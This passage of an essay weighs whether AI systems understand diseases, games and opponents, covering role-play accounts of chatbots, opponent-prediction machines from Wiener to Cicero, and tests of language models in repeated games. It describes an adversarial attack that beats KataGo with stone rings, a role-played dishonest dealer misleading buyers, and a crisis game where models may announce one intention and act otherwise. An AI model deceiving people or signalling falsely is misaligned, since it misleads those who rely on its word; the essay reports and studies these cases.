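Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) complained that people had misread him as saying that chatbots are "just" next-word predictors and so can't have beliefs. He meant that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a chatbot, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word is naturally used in situations like one where somebody wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and adjusts what she says. A simple chatbot can't go and look, but the need for caution lessens as a system gains the ability to process images, fetch web pages, run code and finally control a body.

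By this standard, the warning applies much less to today's agents than to the chatbots of 2022, because an agent that runs a program and reads the error message is doing something like looking into the pot. Adding tools can also change what a system can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

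### Dialogue as role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) admits that avoiding mental words altogether makes prose clumsy. It suggests saying that a chatbot plays a character who has beliefs. Hidden text at the start of the conversation describes, say, a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character would. The user's messages can then change the character.

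Shanahan and his co-authors think that a chatbot maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it. A chatbot with nowhere to make private notes doesn't choose one, and only has to give answers that fit its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits those answers equally well.

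Describing chatbots this way still allows a tester to distinguish three kinds of false statement:

- **Invention.** If the model is making something up, its answers vary widely when the tester generates them again.
- **Outdated information.** A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions, and will say so consistently.
- **Deception.** A model playing a dishonest car dealer misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. A tester can catch it by playing both buyers.

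The account has limits. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models trained only to predict text, and they were unsure how well the metaphor fits other models. Another limit is that a chatbot that privately recorded its object would stick to it.

The account is also hard to apply to understanding. An actor can play a dying man without dying, but someone who plays a chess master and keeps beating strong opponents has to find good moves. Shanahan's later paper *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) accepts a similar point about factual questions, finding little difference between role-playing answering them and really answering them, but it still treats a chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as mere role play. Understanding a disease seems closer to answering factual questions than to wanting to survive, so role-played understanding may differ little from real understanding.

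### The mind that readers supply

Emily Bender's octopus fooled the islander because the islander assumed that a person was writing the replies. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues generalized this point in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots," arguing that people make sense of any message by working out what the writer believes and is trying to convey. People do this automatically, even when a program produced the text, and so they seem to find a mind behind it.

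Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, apply the argument to everyday language. They object to saying that AI systems make up facts, make mistakes or even answer questions, because such descriptions can hide important limitations of what they call "probabilistic automation systems." Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues for changing the vocabulary on more practical grounds, because human-like language can lead users to trust a system too much and can make developers seem less responsible for what it does.

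If readers would sense a mind behind fluent text whether or not there was one, their impression is poor evidence of understanding. This is a serious problem for Cappelen and Dever, who rely on people's skill at telling what has a mind. But the impression could still be correct, because people make the same automatic inference about one another and are usually right. Bender and Inie's advice is also hard to follow consistently. When a program gives 13 as the sum of 5 and 7, people need some word for what went wrong, and "mistake" seems harmless.

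### Large models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) instead groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses many facts about production into one number, which a buyer can act on without understanding how the product is made. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter similarly draws on thousands of earlier job applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

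Farrell and colleagues think that treating large models as intelligent agents is as misconceived as asking whether the price of copper understands mining. Intelligent agents can explore a changing world and revise their ideas about it. Large models, they say, have "no conception of truth and falsity", and making them bigger won't change this. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on their work, calls it a category error to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making. Farrell and colleagues accept that some future artificial system could have the abilities of an agent, so they aren't objecting to machine understanding in principle.

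The comparison helps explain where a model's information comes from, but not what the model does with it. No one can work out from the price of copper what would happen if a particular mine flooded, while a language model can at least produce an answer, which may be right. *Six misconceptions about large language models* also describes FunSearch, which discovered new mathematical constructions by pairing a language model with a program that evaluated its proposals. A library catalogue couldn't have generated those proposals, although the discoveries also depended on the evaluating program.

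Farrell and colleagues also predict that large models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. This matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model.

### Is the claim false, or is the question idle?

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann distinguish two groups of people who dismiss talk of machine understanding. Deflationists say such talk is false, because language models don't understand anything. Indifferentists say it is pointless to ask whether the models understand, because only results matter.

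A deflationist has to say what understanding requires and show that models lack it, whereas an indifferentist can choose a model by its results without doing either. Queloz and Beckmann count Shanahan as a deflationist, but his 2024 clarification makes this doubtful, since he was giving advice about which words to use and expected that advice to change as systems changed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* is closer to indifferentism when it proposes asking which tasks a system can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind.

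### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann argue against both positions with the example of a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling case. The model suggests an intriguing diagnosis, and she has to decide how far to trust it. She can't judge the diagnosis by its result, because she doesn't yet know whether it is right.

Suppose someone deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis takes the deflationist's advice and avoids mental words. She can describe the model exactly, as a series of matrix operations, but that description would be just as true if the diagnosis were absurd. Saying that the model "only matches patterns" doesn't help either, because some patterns reflect the causes of a disease and others reflect the way people write about it. If she trusts only the first kind, she is already drawing much the same distinction that people draw between understanding and parroting.

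If she looked at the model's record instead, as the indifferentist suggests, even a high benchmark score would be little help with an unusual patient. She can't tell which past cases resemble this patient's without already knowing the cause of the illness.

That leaves the process that produced the answer. Queloz and Beckmann argue that only something that persists in the model across cases can justify trusting it with a new case. They also point out that any useful question about this process resembles some philosopher's account of understanding.

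| What the doctor might ask | The account it resembles |
| --- | --- |
| Does the model's answer depend on the things that would make a difference to the disease? | Woodward's what-if questions |
| Does it still succeed when someone rewords the case or presents a new kind of case? | Hills's abilities |
| Does the diagnosis fit what the model says about complications and treatment? | Kvanvig's grasp of connections |
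| Has it found a rule that covers many cases? | Freeborn's compact inner model |

Whichever question she chooses, she uses a distinction that the word "understanding" already marked. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has reintroduced the concept "in all but name."

An indifferentist could answer that doctors often rely on treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered its mechanism, because they could see that it worked. Good results may also be enough reason to rely on a model that reads thousands of similar scans, provided somebody keeps checking its answers. But those results are a much weaker guide when a patient is unlike the others, as the doctor's patient is in the example.

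People can also use a model better without knowing more about the process. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did only 2 percentage points better at diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could have been chance. GPT-4 alone did 16 points better than the doctors without it. In a follow-up trial on the same cases, the doctor and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then synthesized the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The researchers got this improvement by changing how doctors worked with the model, without first settling what it understood.

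### "Reliable for the right reasons"

A deflationist has a better reply: accept the distinction and still refuse the word "understands." Shanahan's 2022 paper shows how this might work. People can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by the rules of logic, because its computation mirrors the steps of a valid argument. Shanahan thought that researchers could fully trust the arguments of a language model working alone only if they found a mechanism inside it that did the same. He states this demanding standard for the process without using the word "understands."

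The doctor could similarly ask whether the model is reliable for the right reasons, meaning that it reaches correct diagnoses because its processing follows the causes of disease. These reasons need not be anything the model has in mind. An engineer can distinguish a bridge that stands because its cables are strong from one that stands only because no heavy lorry has crossed it yet, without implying that the first bridge understands anything.

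The phrase seems to tell the doctor everything needed to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. Someone who hears that a model "understands" a disease may also expect it to explain its diagnosis correctly and notice its own errors, and Queloz and Beckmann themselves warn against relying on such inferences. Their definition of AI understanding keeps the link with trust but drops the assumption that having one ability means having the others. A deflationist can fairly ask why they keep the word after removing so much of what it ordinarily implies.

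They could answer that "the right reasons" needs explaining. For a disease, the explanation would be that the model's inner states correspond to causes and symptoms, and that the model uses those states consistently with how the causes and symptoms depend on one another. On a model-based account, that is understanding, so someone who holds such an account and still avoids the word can only be worried about how listeners will take it. Searle thinks that no program is enough for understanding, so he could accept the whole explanation and still deny that the model understands anything. The reintroduction argument therefore gives him no reason to change his mind.

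Deflationists would therefore have to stop using "it's only statistics" as an argument, since that is equally true of good and bad diagnoses. They would need to name a further requirement, such as experience or a shared world, and admit that a model could fail to meet it and still deserve the doctor's trust. Indifferentists would have to accept that results alone are a poor guide in unusual cases. Queloz and Beckmann would have to concede that the doctor needs a distinction but can draw it without the word "understands". A hospital could specify which conditions a model may be used for, and what evidence about its workings supports that use, without saying that it understands them.

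## What predicting an opponent requires

Unlike an illness, an opponent may change its behaviour to defeat a prediction, so people are quick to say that a machine understands its opponent when it keeps anticipating what the opponent will do. Engineers have built such machines since the 1940s. Some contain little more than a weighted average of past positions, while others represent what another player wants or believes, and a good score isn't always enough to tell the two kinds apart.

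### Extrapolating a flight path

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the plane was going to be. The simplest method assumes that it will keep flying in a straight line. If Xₙ is its position now, measured in one direction, and Xₙ₋₁₀ is its position ten seconds ago, then its position in 20 seconds should be:

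3Xₙ − 2Xₙ₋₁₀

For example, a plane that was 2,000 yards east of the gun ten seconds ago and is 3,000 yards east now should be 5,000 yards east when the shell arrives.

Wiener's method predicted the plane's position from a weighted sum of its positions at each of the last ten seconds, with weights chosen to minimize the average squared error. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) compared this with the straight-line method on recorded flights, counting a hit whenever a prediction fell within 40 yards of the plane. On the flight he had used to calculate the weights, his method scored 43 hits and the straight-line method 41. On a second flight, with the same weights, his method scored 48 and the straight-line method 53. He concluded that the gain was too small to justify building new equipment.

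Wiener's method predicted better over shorter times. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) describes how officials who saw his device predict a couple of seconds ahead found it uncanny. Wiener came to believe that a machine that can predict a pilot's actions has captured the pilot's intention.

Wiener's calculation doesn't distinguish the pilot from the plane. If a plane rocks from side to side every two seconds, the calculation is the same whether the cause is the pilot, a design fault or the wind. The machine could predict the rocking perfectly without representing what the pilot is trying to do.

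Wiener later distinguished an opponent that can't change the rules, such as nature, from one that bluffs and changes its strategy to win. A bomber holding a steady course is more like nature, while a pilot who weaves to avoid being hit is the other kind of opponent. In January 1943, Wiener advised that evasive flight at 10,000 feet or more was not worth trying to predict, because the path curved too much while the shell was in the air. Successful prediction can also destroy the regularity it depends on. The officials who circulated his report pointed out that if guns became deadly enough against planes that flew straight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight.

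### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that a player who chooses at random, with equal odds, will break even on average whatever the other player does. But people find it hard to be random, and in the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a relay machine to exploit this. Hagelbarger presented his machine in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) as a step towards computers that could adjust to the changing needs of telephone customers.

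Shannon's machine was the simpler of the two. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reproduces the rule from his memo. The machine classifies the player's situation by three facts:

1. whether the player won or lost the round before last;
2. whether the player then repeated that choice or changed it;
3. whether the player won or lost the last round.

Each fact has two possible values, so there are eight situations. For each situation, the machine stores whether the player repeated or changed their choice after each of the last two times it arose. If the player did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that the player will do it again. Otherwise the machine plays at random.

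Suppose Ann loses with heads, changes to tails and loses again. The last two times she lost, changed and lost again, she then changed once more, so the machine predicts heads. It doesn't record why she changes, and it would make the same prediction if she had made the same choices by the second hand of a clock.

Hagelbarger's machine used the same eight situations, but defined them by its own choices and results instead of its opponent's. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes its rule. For each situation, a counter running from −3 to +3 recorded whether the machine would have done better to repeat its choice or to change it. The machine also stored whether it had won its last two plays in that situation. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with a probability of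 3/4, and if it had lost both, it played at random. Because the counter stopped at 3 in either direction, a few rounds in a situation were enough to reverse the machine's preference there.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. The advantage is small, but luck would almost never produce about 320 more wins than an even split over so many plays. When the engineers connected it to Shannon's machine, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software and got a similar result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over games of 100 plays. They also wrote a program that searched the whole history of a game for longer repeated patterns, and it beat both older designs. One can therefore improve a table of habits a good deal without adding anything about the opponent's reasons.

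Shannon called his memo "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes his remark that the machine's way of playing is closer to Edgar Allan Poe's than to that of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins at a similar game by judging how clever each opponent is. Shannon's machine also looks for a weakness to exploit, but it doesn't judge how clever its opponent is.

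Someone who knows the rule can exploit the machine in turn. In each of the eight situations, she repeats her choice the first two times, changes it the next two times, and so on. When her last two responses in a situation were the same, the machine predicts the same response again, so she does the opposite and wins. When they were different, the machine plays at random and she wins half the time. She therefore wins about three quarters of all plays, and can do so indefinitely, because the machine cannot represent the possibility that she is predicting it.

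### Playing well without studying the opponent

A system can also succeed by making itself hard to exploit. In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. In poker, an equilibrium strategy specifies how often to bet, call or fold with each possible hand, including how often to bluff. With two players, this strategy can't lose on average. Unlike the random strategy in matching pennies, it also makes money from many of an opponent's mistakes, without identifying them.

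Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built in 2019, uses a related method for six-player poker. It first played an enormous number of hands against copies of itself and gradually learned to take the actions that would have won more money more often. During a real game, it also searches ahead. The search lets each player choose among several ways of continuing, such as raising more often or folding more often, so that Pluribus doesn't rely on a single guess about how the others will play. With more than two players, no theorem guarantees that this process reaches an equilibrium, or that an equilibrium strategy is safe, but Pluribus beat professionals.

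The poker program Pluribus doesn't adapt to the people at the table. It treats a player who has folded to every large bet the same as one who has never folded. It estimates which cards the others may hold by assuming that they bet as its own strategy would. A good human player might win more money from the habitual folder by bluffing him constantly, at the risk that he was only pretending to be timid.

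AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind developed for chess, shogi and Go, also treats the opponent as a copy of itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program then explores possible continuations by selecting a promising move, switching to the opponent's side of the board, selecting a promising reply by the same rule with the same network, and so on. The search in effect assumes that the opponent chooses moves as AlphaZero does, tries to win and can see the whole board.

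Antikythera's *Other Minds* observes that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, didn't try to model its opponent's psychology or learn during a game, and argues that this need not be a defect. In Go and chess, both players can see the whole board, so the best move against perfect play depends only on the position and the rules. A player who relies on an opponent's weakness may also fall into a trap if the opponent is only pretending to be weak.

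Treating the opponent as an equal can make a player miss a chance to win. Suppose a chess player in a losing position can choose between two moves. One loses slowly whatever happens. The other is a trap that loses at once to a single obscure reply but wins if the opponent misses it. A program that expects its opponent to find the reply has no reason to try the trap. Someone who knows that her opponent always overlooks such replies should try it, even if she understands chess much less well than the program. Dennett's method for predicting a chess computer allowed for this kind of knowledge because it included any information about a particular player's limits and preferences.

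### Representing how the other player thinks

Tian and colleagues wrote a penny-matching program that includes a theory of how its opponent reasons. In this theory, a level-0 player expects the opponent to repeat their last choice, and responds to that. A level-1 player expects to face a level-0 player, a level-2 player expects a level-1 player, and so on. After each round, the program updates its estimate of the human's level and of how the human changes level after a win or a loss. The program beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

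This is much closer to Poe's schoolboy, but it differs less from a table of habits than it seems to. Only two choices are possible, so the levels repeat in a cycle of four. After a win, players at levels 0 and 3 repeat their last choice, and players at levels 1 and 2 change it. After a loss, players at levels 0 and 1 change, and players at levels 2 and 3 repeat. Tian and colleagues use this cycle to simplify their calculation, so the program largely learns when the player tends to repeat or change. They suggest that their results are evidence that people really move between levels of reasoning, but the 27 victories are weak evidence for this, since players who never reasoned about the machine could show much the same pattern.

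A more general system of this kind is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained to watch simple agents moving around small grids. Each grid contained walls and coloured objects, and different agents preferred different objects. ToMnet has three parts:

- A *character net* turns an agent's behaviour in past episodes into a short list of numbers.
- A *mental state net* does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
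- A *prediction net* combines the two with the present scene to predict what the agent will do next.

The network's weights store general expectations about agents, and the lists of numbers distinguish one agent from another. If an agent once went out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere on a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, since the agent might have chosen that object only because it was close. In another experiment, ToMnet sorted agents that had no memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored clockwise and one that explored anticlockwise.

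Some of the agents could see only the 25 squares around them. When such an agent reached an intermediate goal, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would change places. If this happened out of its sight, the agent still based its next move on the old arrangement. The design resembles the Sally-Anne test for children, in which Sally leaves a toy in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child must say where Sally will look. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet passed tests of this kind.

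The basic version of ToMnet predicts only behaviour, so passing the test doesn't establish that the numbers in its middle layers stand for beliefs. The researchers also trained a version to predict the beliefs themselves. They could do this because they had built the agents to estimate where the objects were, which isn't possible with a human opponent. ToMnet also observed the agents without taking part, and they had no reason to mislead it.

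Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, has to deal with players who do have such reasons. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A model trained on human games first predicts each player's moves from the board and the messages. Cicero then adjusts the predictions to allow for what each player stands to gain. Simplified to a single player's choice, the rule is:

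P(move) is proportional to H(move) × e^(V(move)/λ)

H is the probability suggested by human games, V is the move's value to the player who makes it, and λ controls how closely the prediction stays to human habits. Suppose human games suggest an 80% chance that France keeps its promise to Cicero and a 20% chance that it attacks. If attacking is worth 2λ more to France than keeping the promise, the weight of attacking becomes 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, against 0.8 for keeping the promise. The predicted chance of an attack rises from 20% to about 65%. With the same difference in value but a λ ten times as large, it would be about 23%.

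Cicero uses these predictions to choose its own moves and writes messages that fit its plans. Unlike a table of habits, the rule represents France's aims as well as its likely behaviour. It doesn't represent France's beliefs, although the messages used to calculate H may carry information about them.

### The guard who moves

An invented example shows how different mechanisms can produce the same score. A thief enters a building every night by the left door or the right door. A guard stands at the left door. The thief avoids him on 90% of nights and carelessly uses the left door on the rest. Three programs predict which door the thief will use.

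The *habit table* predicts the door that the thief has used most often. The *position rule* predicts the door where the guard isn't. The *belief model* predicts the door where the thief believes the guard isn't. All three predict the right-hand door, so each is correct 90% of the time, and more rounds under these conditions won't distinguish them.

The guard now moves to the right door. If the thief sees this, he switches to the left door in 90% of rounds. If he doesn't see it, he still thinks the guard is on the left and keeps choosing the right door in 90% of rounds. The scores below are for predictions made before the programs can learn from the change and before the thief has discovered where the guard is.

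| Predictor | Before the move | After a move the thief saw | After a move the thief didn't see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit table | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Position rule | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Belief model | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A tester who used only moves that the thief saw would find that the habit table predicts badly, but couldn't tell the position rule from the belief model. With only unseen moves, the tester would find that the position rule predicts badly, but might conclude that the habit table was as good as the belief model. If the thief sees half of the moves, the habit table and the position rule both average 50%, and the belief model stays at 90%.

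The timing of the test also matters. Suppose the habit table needs two rounds to replace an old habit, and the tester averages its score over the 50 rounds after a seen move. The table scores 10% in the first two rounds and 90% in the other 48, for an average of about 87%. From that average, an observer could easily conclude that the table understands why the thief changed doors. But recovering after a change shows only that a system learns from what the opponent does. Its prediction immediately after the change is more informative, because it can't yet have learned the new pattern from the thief's behaviour.

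Even perfect results on these tests wouldn't show that a program represents beliefs. A fourth program, the *last-seen rule*, predicts that the thief will avoid the door where he last saw the guard. It needs a record of where the guard was whenever the thief had a clear view of him, but it doesn't need to represent beliefs. It scores 90% in every column, the same as the belief model.

To separate them, the tester needs a case where the thief's belief doesn't match what he last saw. An accomplice could telephone him to say the guard has moved to the right door. The belief model predicts that the thief will use the left door, while the last-seen rule predicts that he will use the right. But someone could extend the rule to cover where the thief last saw the guard *or heard that he was*. The tester could then add a case where the thief has reason to think the accomplice is lying, and someone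 could extend the rule again.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in animals. In experiments published in 2000 and 2001, Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for food from opposite sides of a room. Subordinates usually leave food to a dominant that can get it. But when one piece was in the open and another was behind a barrier, where only the subordinate could see it, the subordinate tended to go for the hidden piece.

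Later trials resembled the guard's seen and unseen moves. A person hid food behind a barrier, sometimes while the dominant chimpanzee watched and sometimes not. Subordinates were more willing to go for the food if the dominant hadn't seen it being hidden, or if a dominant that hadn't watched replaced one that had. Hare and his colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know something about what others have and haven't seen.

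Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied in 2003 that a chimpanzee could succeed by reading behaviour alone. It might have learned to avoid food that the dominant now present was facing when the food was hidden, which is a version of the last-seen rule. A chimpanzee can't observe another's mental states directly, so even one that reasoned about seeing would first have to notice where the other's head and eyes were pointing. Povinelli and Vonk argued that it could predict the other's behaviour directly from those observations, and that the experiments couldn't show whether it also thought about what the other had seen.

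Their objection applies to far more than chimpanzees. *Other Minds* says that Portia spiders, which pluck the webs of other spiders to lure them, must model the mental state of their prey when they hunt. But it also says that Portia spiders learn by trial and error which signals work on each species. A table of signals and responses could therefore account for much of this behavior.

In the 1990s, Andrew Whiten suggested a way to justify crediting an animal with more than a collection of rules. Suppose that five different cues indicate that a rival knows where some food is, and that this knowledge matters to four different decisions. An animal that links each cue separately to each decision needs 20 links. If all the cues feed into a single inner state that guides all the decisions, it needs only 9. An animal that learns a sixth cue in connection with one decision should also apply it immediately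 to the other three if it has the shared state, but not if its rules are separate.

Whiten's test provides evidence of a shared inner state that functions as a belief. A critic can always call that state a representation of a complicated behavioural pattern instead of a representation of belief. But the critic's description is then as abstract as the belief model, and it is no longer clear what the two sides disagree about.

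Cecilia Heyes proposed a more direct test, which Povinelli and Vonk adopted in their own version. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for their colour. It can see through the red pair but not the blue pair. It then meets people wearing the goggles. If it treats those in blue as unable to see, it must have used its own experience of wearing the goggles, because it had never before seen how people in blue goggles behave.

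This excludes many rules, but perhaps not all of them. The chimpanzee might have noticed that it couldn't find food while wearing the blue goggles, and expected the same of others, without thinking about sight. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a related experiment in 2019 with a barrier instead of goggles. Apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to expect a person behind it to act on a false belief, unlike apes that had found it see-through. This is good evidence against rules learned only from watching others, but it leaves open whether the apes were applying an idea of seeing.

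In some ways a goggles test would be easier to run on a machine. The designers of a grid world could let a program learn that blue squares block its own view, and check every training record to confirm that it had never watched another agent on one. This would be much harder to ensure with a large language model, because its training text is full of descriptions of what people do when they can't see.

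### The game and the opponent

Understanding chess is different from understanding a particular chess player. To understand a game, a system has to grasp how pieces, moves and outcomes depend on one another, while to understand an opponent, it has to grasp how actions depend on what the opponent wants, perceives and believes, or at least on the opponent's habits. There is a strong case that AlphaZero understands chess, but it contains nothing specific to the person it is playing. Shannon's machine has information about one person's habits, but only as much about its game as its relays need to score a round. The man in Searle's chess room could win by following his rule book without knowing anything about chess or his opponent.

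Frank Lantz thinks game programs lack something more basic. He compares them to a card printed with the best way to play blackjack. A person who uses the card is playing blackjack, but the card isn't. The card distinguishes a 6 from a 7, in a sense, but not blackjack from gin rummy. Lantz argues that AlphaGo and its successors are likewise only very complex strategies, since they can't see the game, notice that they keep losing, or decide to do something else.

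Lantz is right that winning moves don't show that a program knows it is playing. But a system can grasp how the parts of a Go position depend on one another without representing itself as a player. Responding to losses can also be very simple. Hagelbarger's machine recorded whether it was losing in a given situation and, if it was, played at random instead of following its counter. Few people would say that this showed it understood the game. Lantz presumably wants a program that could find a new strategy on its own, which would require much more.

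A tester can vary one of the two targets and keep the other fixed. To find out whether a program uses information about its opponent, the tester can present the same position twice, once after a record of a reckless player's games and once after a record of a cautious player's. AlphaZero would have no basis for playing differently, while a program with an opponent model might set a trap for the reckless player. To test the program's grasp of the game, the tester can keep the opponent the same and change the position or a rule. A program that had learned only one player's favourite openings would then do badly, even if it had predicted her moves well before.

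## How AI systems fare against opponents and in unfamiliar settings

KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, can lose to an opponent that plays badly. Researchers discovered this by searching for positions it couldn't handle. Researchers have also tested language models for a similar purpose, using repeated games, a simulated nuclear crisis, stories about what people believe, and games without instructions.

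### KataGo and the ring

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program had a very good opponent model because it ran KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero treats its opponent as a copy of itself. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs can beat the program.

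The attack works by getting KataGo's stones to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo continues to predict an almost certain win until it is too late to save the ring. More searching doesn't reliably prevent this, since the attack can succeed even when KataGo's search visits positions ten million times per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

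KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023 that made 4,096 visits per move. After the developers added more positions, another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, even when that version made 65,536 visits per move. The lower win rates suggest that the training helped. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network, but further attackers beat those versions too, mostly with other rings.

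One could call this a local fault. Strong players rarely produce such rings against each other, and experts in any subject also have blind spots. In the positions that strong players do reach, KataGo judges the safety of groups better than professionals do.

But training on some rings didn't reliably teach KataGo to handle others, although humans can handle the new shapes easily. If KataGo had a sound grasp of when a group is in danger and had only lacked examples of rings, that training should have been enough. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has suggested that the network may count a group's empty neighbours by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could circle back, so that the network counts the same points again and overestimates the group's safety. If he is right, KataGo uses a shortcut that works only when groups don't form a loop.

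The failure concerns capture, a basic rule of Go, so it is more serious than not knowing a rare opening. KataGo's record is evidence that it understands the positions that arise in ordinary strong play, but not that it understands every position an opponent could create. KataGo also keeps losing in the same way because it doesn't learn from its games against a particular opponent.

### Predicting a pattern without using it

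Language models can take account of an opponent's earlier moves when the text they receive includes those moves. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Elif Akata and colleagues studied how well models use this information.

One of their games is called Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. Suppose a shared evening is worth 10 points to the person who gets their favourite and 7 to the other, and an evening apart is worth nothing. People who play this repeatedly tend to take turns. Over ten rounds with a partner who alternates, a player who takes turns in step earns 85 points. A player who always chooses their own favourite meets the partner only half the time and earns 50.

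GPT-4 did poorly against a simple program that alternated between options, because it kept choosing its own favourite. To test whether it had missed the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the program's next choice. After a few rounds it predicted the alternation correctly, but it still didn't alternate when it chose its own moves. The researchers also changed the details of the game, and GPT-4 settled on whichever option it preferred in each version.

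GPT-4 probably wasn't insisting on its favourite as a sensible strategy against a partner who might give in, because it coordinated much better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move and then use that prediction to choose its own. GPT-4 could produce the right information when asked, but that information didn't guide its choices. Dennett's man with an encyclopedia he can't read is in a similar position, except that a change in the instructions was enough to help GPT-4.

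Whether GPT-4 understood the alternating player therefore depends on which ability counts as understanding. It could predict the player's moves, but it couldn't reliably use its predictions to achieve a goal. Anyone who says it understood the player would need to add that it did so only when the prompt connected the prediction to its own choice.

Later models vary widely in this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of the repeated rounds, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Claude's result is weaker evidence of opponent modelling than it looks, because the two players' choices already matched fairly often in the first round, before either had seen the other's choices. Two copies of a model can match simply because they tend to choose the same way.

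In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, while Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. The models' written reasons referred to the opponent's strategy and how long the game might last. The moves alone are weaker evidence of understanding than these reasons, since a program can retaliate by following a one-line rule about the opponent's last move.

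*Hypothetical Minds*, presented by Logan Cross and colleagues in 2025, connects an opponent model to success more directly. Their agent uses a language model to write several guesses about another player's strategy, predicts what the player would do under each, and gives more weight to the guesses that predict well. The researchers tested it in several games, including a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players move around collecting items before they confront each other. The agent did better than other language-model agents, and tests with parts of the system removed showed that checking and revising the guesses was important in the harder cases. The opponent model affects the agent's play through a procedure the researchers designed, so the result supports a claim about the whole agent more than one about the language model by itself.

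### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a much more elaborate test in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

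Both leaders moved at the same time. On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. **Reflection.** It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its rival.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next action and stated its confidence.
3. **Decision.** It announced an intention, called a signal, and chose an action, which could be different.

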